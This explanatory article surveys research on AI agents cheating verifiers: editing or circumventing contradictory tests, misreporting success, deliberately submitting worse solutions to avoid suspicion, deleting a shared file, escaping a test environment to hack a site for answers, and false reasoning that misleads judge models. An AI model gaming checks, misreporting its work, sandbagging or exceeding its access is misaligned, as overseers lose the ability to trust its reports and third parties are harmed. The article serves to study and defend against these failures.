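More varied training could strengthen this tendency. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 kinds of task, each with its own weak point. A trick for one weak point earns a reward on a thousandth of the tasks, while a habit of finding out what the check measures earns one on all of them. With more variety, the same amount of training therefore reinforces each trick less but the habit just as much. Developers would normally correct a bad habit by adding tasks on which it fails. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work here, because a model that correctly predicts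 what the grader will reward scores as well as one that does what the developers intended. The o3 experiment did not vary the mix of tasks, so it doesn't test whether variety has this effect.

Learning to cheat on some tasks may also change how a model behaves on others. As Højmark and colleagues recount, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that training on overt reward hacking made models misbehave more on prompts unlike those used in training. In a method called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so taking it no longer means going against instructions. This partly prevents the problem, but models trained this way can still generalize badly.

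### Tests that contradict the task

An agent may already tend to aim at the check instead of the task when it starts work, without further training. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by making the tests contradict the task. For example, the description asks for a function that recognizes prime numbers, but a test expects the function to reject 7. The agent is told to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test is wrong, so an agent that passes has violated the task.

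The benchmark uses 349 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. Each task has two versions. One changes a single expected value in the tests, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. For the SWE-bench issues, Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the original human fix failed the altered tests.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value. An agent might take a single changed value to be the intended behavior, so some of these passes could be misunderstandings. Misunderstanding is a much less likely explanation when two tests contradict each other, because ordinary code can't satisfy both. GPT-5 still passed 54% of those tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. The agents edited the tests or wrote code that behaved differently when the tests ran it. On the puzzles, where the agent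 had only one file to work with, GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the tasks with a changed value.

Letting agents submit again after a failed test raised their average success on the unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised their cheating rate on contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. A system that sends an agent back to work until the tests pass therefore also gives it more reason to cheat. Surprisingly, agents cheated more on issues that were easy in their original form than on difficult ones.

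A second model that reads the record catches only some of this cheating. Claude models found 86–89% of it on the puzzles, but 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one missed case, an agent wrote code that contradicted the task and said this kept the program compatible with older versions. The monitor accepted the explanation.

### How often current agents cheat

Newer models differ enormously. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and each variant runs five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The table lists some of the 20 models, with a few of the figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

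| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's counts include behavior other than attempts to fool a check. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Deleting the file was careless or harmful, but it wouldn't necessarily deceive a verifier. Gray Swan's rates also aren't comparable with those from ImpossibleBench, where honest agents can't pass.

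The rates may be low partly because models recognize when they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe how GPT-5.5 took a conflict between user and grader to be a test and then sided with the user. But outside the tracker, agents have also tried to cheat on a test. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

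Even a low rate of cheating adds up over many runs. If agents cheat in 0.8% of runs, a pool of 32 runs has a 23% chance of including at least one in which the agent cheated. If they cheat in 8% of runs, the chance is 93%. If honest runs rarely pass the verifier and cheating runs usually do, the system will often select a run in which the agent cheated.

On security exercises, cheating can account for much of the apparent success. The agent has to break into a system and return a secret string, and a program checks only the string. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 such exercises and audited every run. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some found published solutions online, and others read the answer from the test system. Earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% and 3.4% of runs. The UK's AI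 Security Institute (AISI) treats its own measurements as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

In everyday use, severe cases seem much rarer. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce and found that agents seriously misreported success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it couldn't get to work, then said it had converted the set.

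Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six models. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated without seeing any example, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When the cheat they saw had been rejected by an AI reviewer, 34% still cheated. Showing agents earlier failed attempts so that they can learn from them may therefore spread cheating.

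### Accounts that mislead a judge

When a judge evaluates the record of an agent's run, the agent's false claims about its own progress can outweigh the evidence. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this on 800 runs by web agents, using a model to rewrite the agents' reasoning while leaving their actions and the screenshots unchanged. In one run, the agent had to book from March 30 but clicked March 31. The judge changed its verdict from failure to success after the rewritten reasoning claimed that the agent had chosen the right date, although the record still showed the wrong click.

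Rewriting runs to include invented progress raised the false-acceptance rates of two judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, by 20 to 30 percentage points. Making the wording more confident without adding new claims raised them by 5 to 10 points. A judge's performance on the original runs poorly predicted how easily the rewritten ones misled it.

An account can have this effect without being deliberately deceptive. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gave 14 judges wrong answers to questions that involve images. Adding a plain explanation that supported the answer lowered the judges' rejection rate by an average of 12.7 points, and an explanation written to persuade lowered it by 12.5 points. Two judges, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

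The results for software fixes are different. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) showed three judges a fix with either the agent's own closing message or an unrelated message by the same agent. Compared with the unrelated message, the agent's own message changed false acceptances by −1.2 to +0.7 points, and no change was statistically significant. The agents' messages may have contained few false claims. A judge can also check a message directly against a fix, but may rely more on the agent's description when reviewing a long series of screenshots.

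Some judges accept answers that have no content. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that certain short, meaningless responses raised false acceptances to 81% for Llama-3-70B and 67% for Qwen2.5-72B, but only 15% for GPT-4o. An agent in training needs to produce such a response only once for the verifier to start rewarding it.

### Keeping a check out of the agent's reach

A check that is not used to select runs or train the agent can reveal when the verifier's scores no longer measure performance on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an accidental example, in which one agent kept rewriting another's instructions to raise its score. One test case was faulty, and no honest agent could pass it. Scores in six test suites suddenly reached 100%, compared with 35% to 89% for honest runs, and the impossible case exposed the cheating. Adding such a case takes almost no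 effort, but it won't catch a cheating agent that deliberately fails it to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues mention a Claude Mythos model that had gained access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

A held-out check also has to cover enough cases. The same team adjusted a judge's instructions until the judge agreed with human labels on 80% of a small sample, but agreement on the full set was 51.9%.

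Hiding the tests brought cheating on ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks close to zero. But it also lowered success on the original tasks, because agents could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them kept most of the benefit of seeing them. This curbed cheating well in Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but less well in models that wrote code to get around them.

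Agents can also interfere with the program that runs the tests. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found exploitable verifiers on many tasks in five command-line benchmarks. Its first remedy is to run the checks in a fresh environment, copying over only the files the agent was supposed to produce. Identifying those files requires an example of a finished result. This protects the verifier from tampering but doesn't improve its tests, so the faulty eigenvalue program would still pass.

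### Making a judge less dependent on the agent's account

Deleting the agent's reasoning from the record removes misleading claims but also useful information. In *Gaming the Judge*, this lowered the share of successful runs that judges recognized as successful, by as much as 13 points for o4-mini. The less drastic step of warning judges not to trust the reasoning reduced the rise in false acceptances when agents invented progress, from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Across judges, though, strong warnings and removal of the reasoning lowered the share of successes recognized by 10 to 20 points.

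This trade may not improve selection. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct runs and 50% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that a run is correct by 1.6. If a warning lowers these rates to 64% and 40%, the ratio is still 1.6, so the judge accepts fewer runs but its approval is no better evidence that a run is correct.

Zhou's remedy requires the judge to commit to its own answer before it uses the one it is checking, and this made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when it was only asked to rework the problem, but just 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer first. False acceptances stayed at zero throughout training when this method supplied the reward.

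This method works only if the judge can solve the problem. In this experiment it could about 93% of the time, far more often than the model that wasn't allowed to reason. The method also needs an answer that a program can match. For a software fix or an office task, a judge would have to do the whole job and then decide whether two different results are equally good.

Evidence from running something depends less on the agent's description, so Sun and colleagues don't let a run pass on its record alone. However, their checks were slow and sometimes relied on files the agent had changed. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) shows that a false note from an earlier screening can change the verdict of a judge with tools, even though the judge can inspect the evidence itself.

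### Clearer instructions and a way to stop

Better instructions are the easiest remedy to apply and can have a large effect. Zhong and colleagues compared four sets of instructions on the puzzles with contradictory tests. The loosest told agents to follow the description and pass all the tests, which is impossible, so some of the agents' cheating was arguably an attempt to do as they were told. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions no longer required them to pass the tests. The strictest set told agents to stop and report faulty tests, which reduced cheating to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. None of the four sets significantly changed the success rate on the original puzzles.

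On SWE-bench, strict wording helped much less, reducing GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54%. Giving agents a formal way to hand the task to a person worked better. GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small drop in success on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Some of the cheating may occur because agents can finish only by passing the tests.

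Kouremetis found a similar pattern in the security exercises. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and a larger share of the remaining cases involved probing the test system. Four models cheated more often under one of the warnings, but each model made only 23 runs with each set of instructions, so chance could explain the increases.

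### Measuring the verifier again after training

A verifier's error rate before an agent is trained doesn't reliably predict its error rate afterwards. Zhou had the same judges assess answers from before and after training. The judge built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 was the strictest on the earlier answers, accepting 44% of the wrong ones. It accepted 93% of the wrong answers from after training, more than the smaller and larger judges did.

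Measuring again requires new runs from the trained agent and a reliable way to find out which are wrong. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a small set of labeled runs to rewrite the judge's criteria so that they match what really happened. Runs used this way can no longer serve as an independent test.

The number of labels a team needs depends on how small a change it wants to detect. With 100 wrong runs, an estimated false-acceptance rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a jump like the one Zhou found. To show that a rise from 10% to 15% isn't due to chance, the team would need several hundred wrong runs each from the old agent and the new one.
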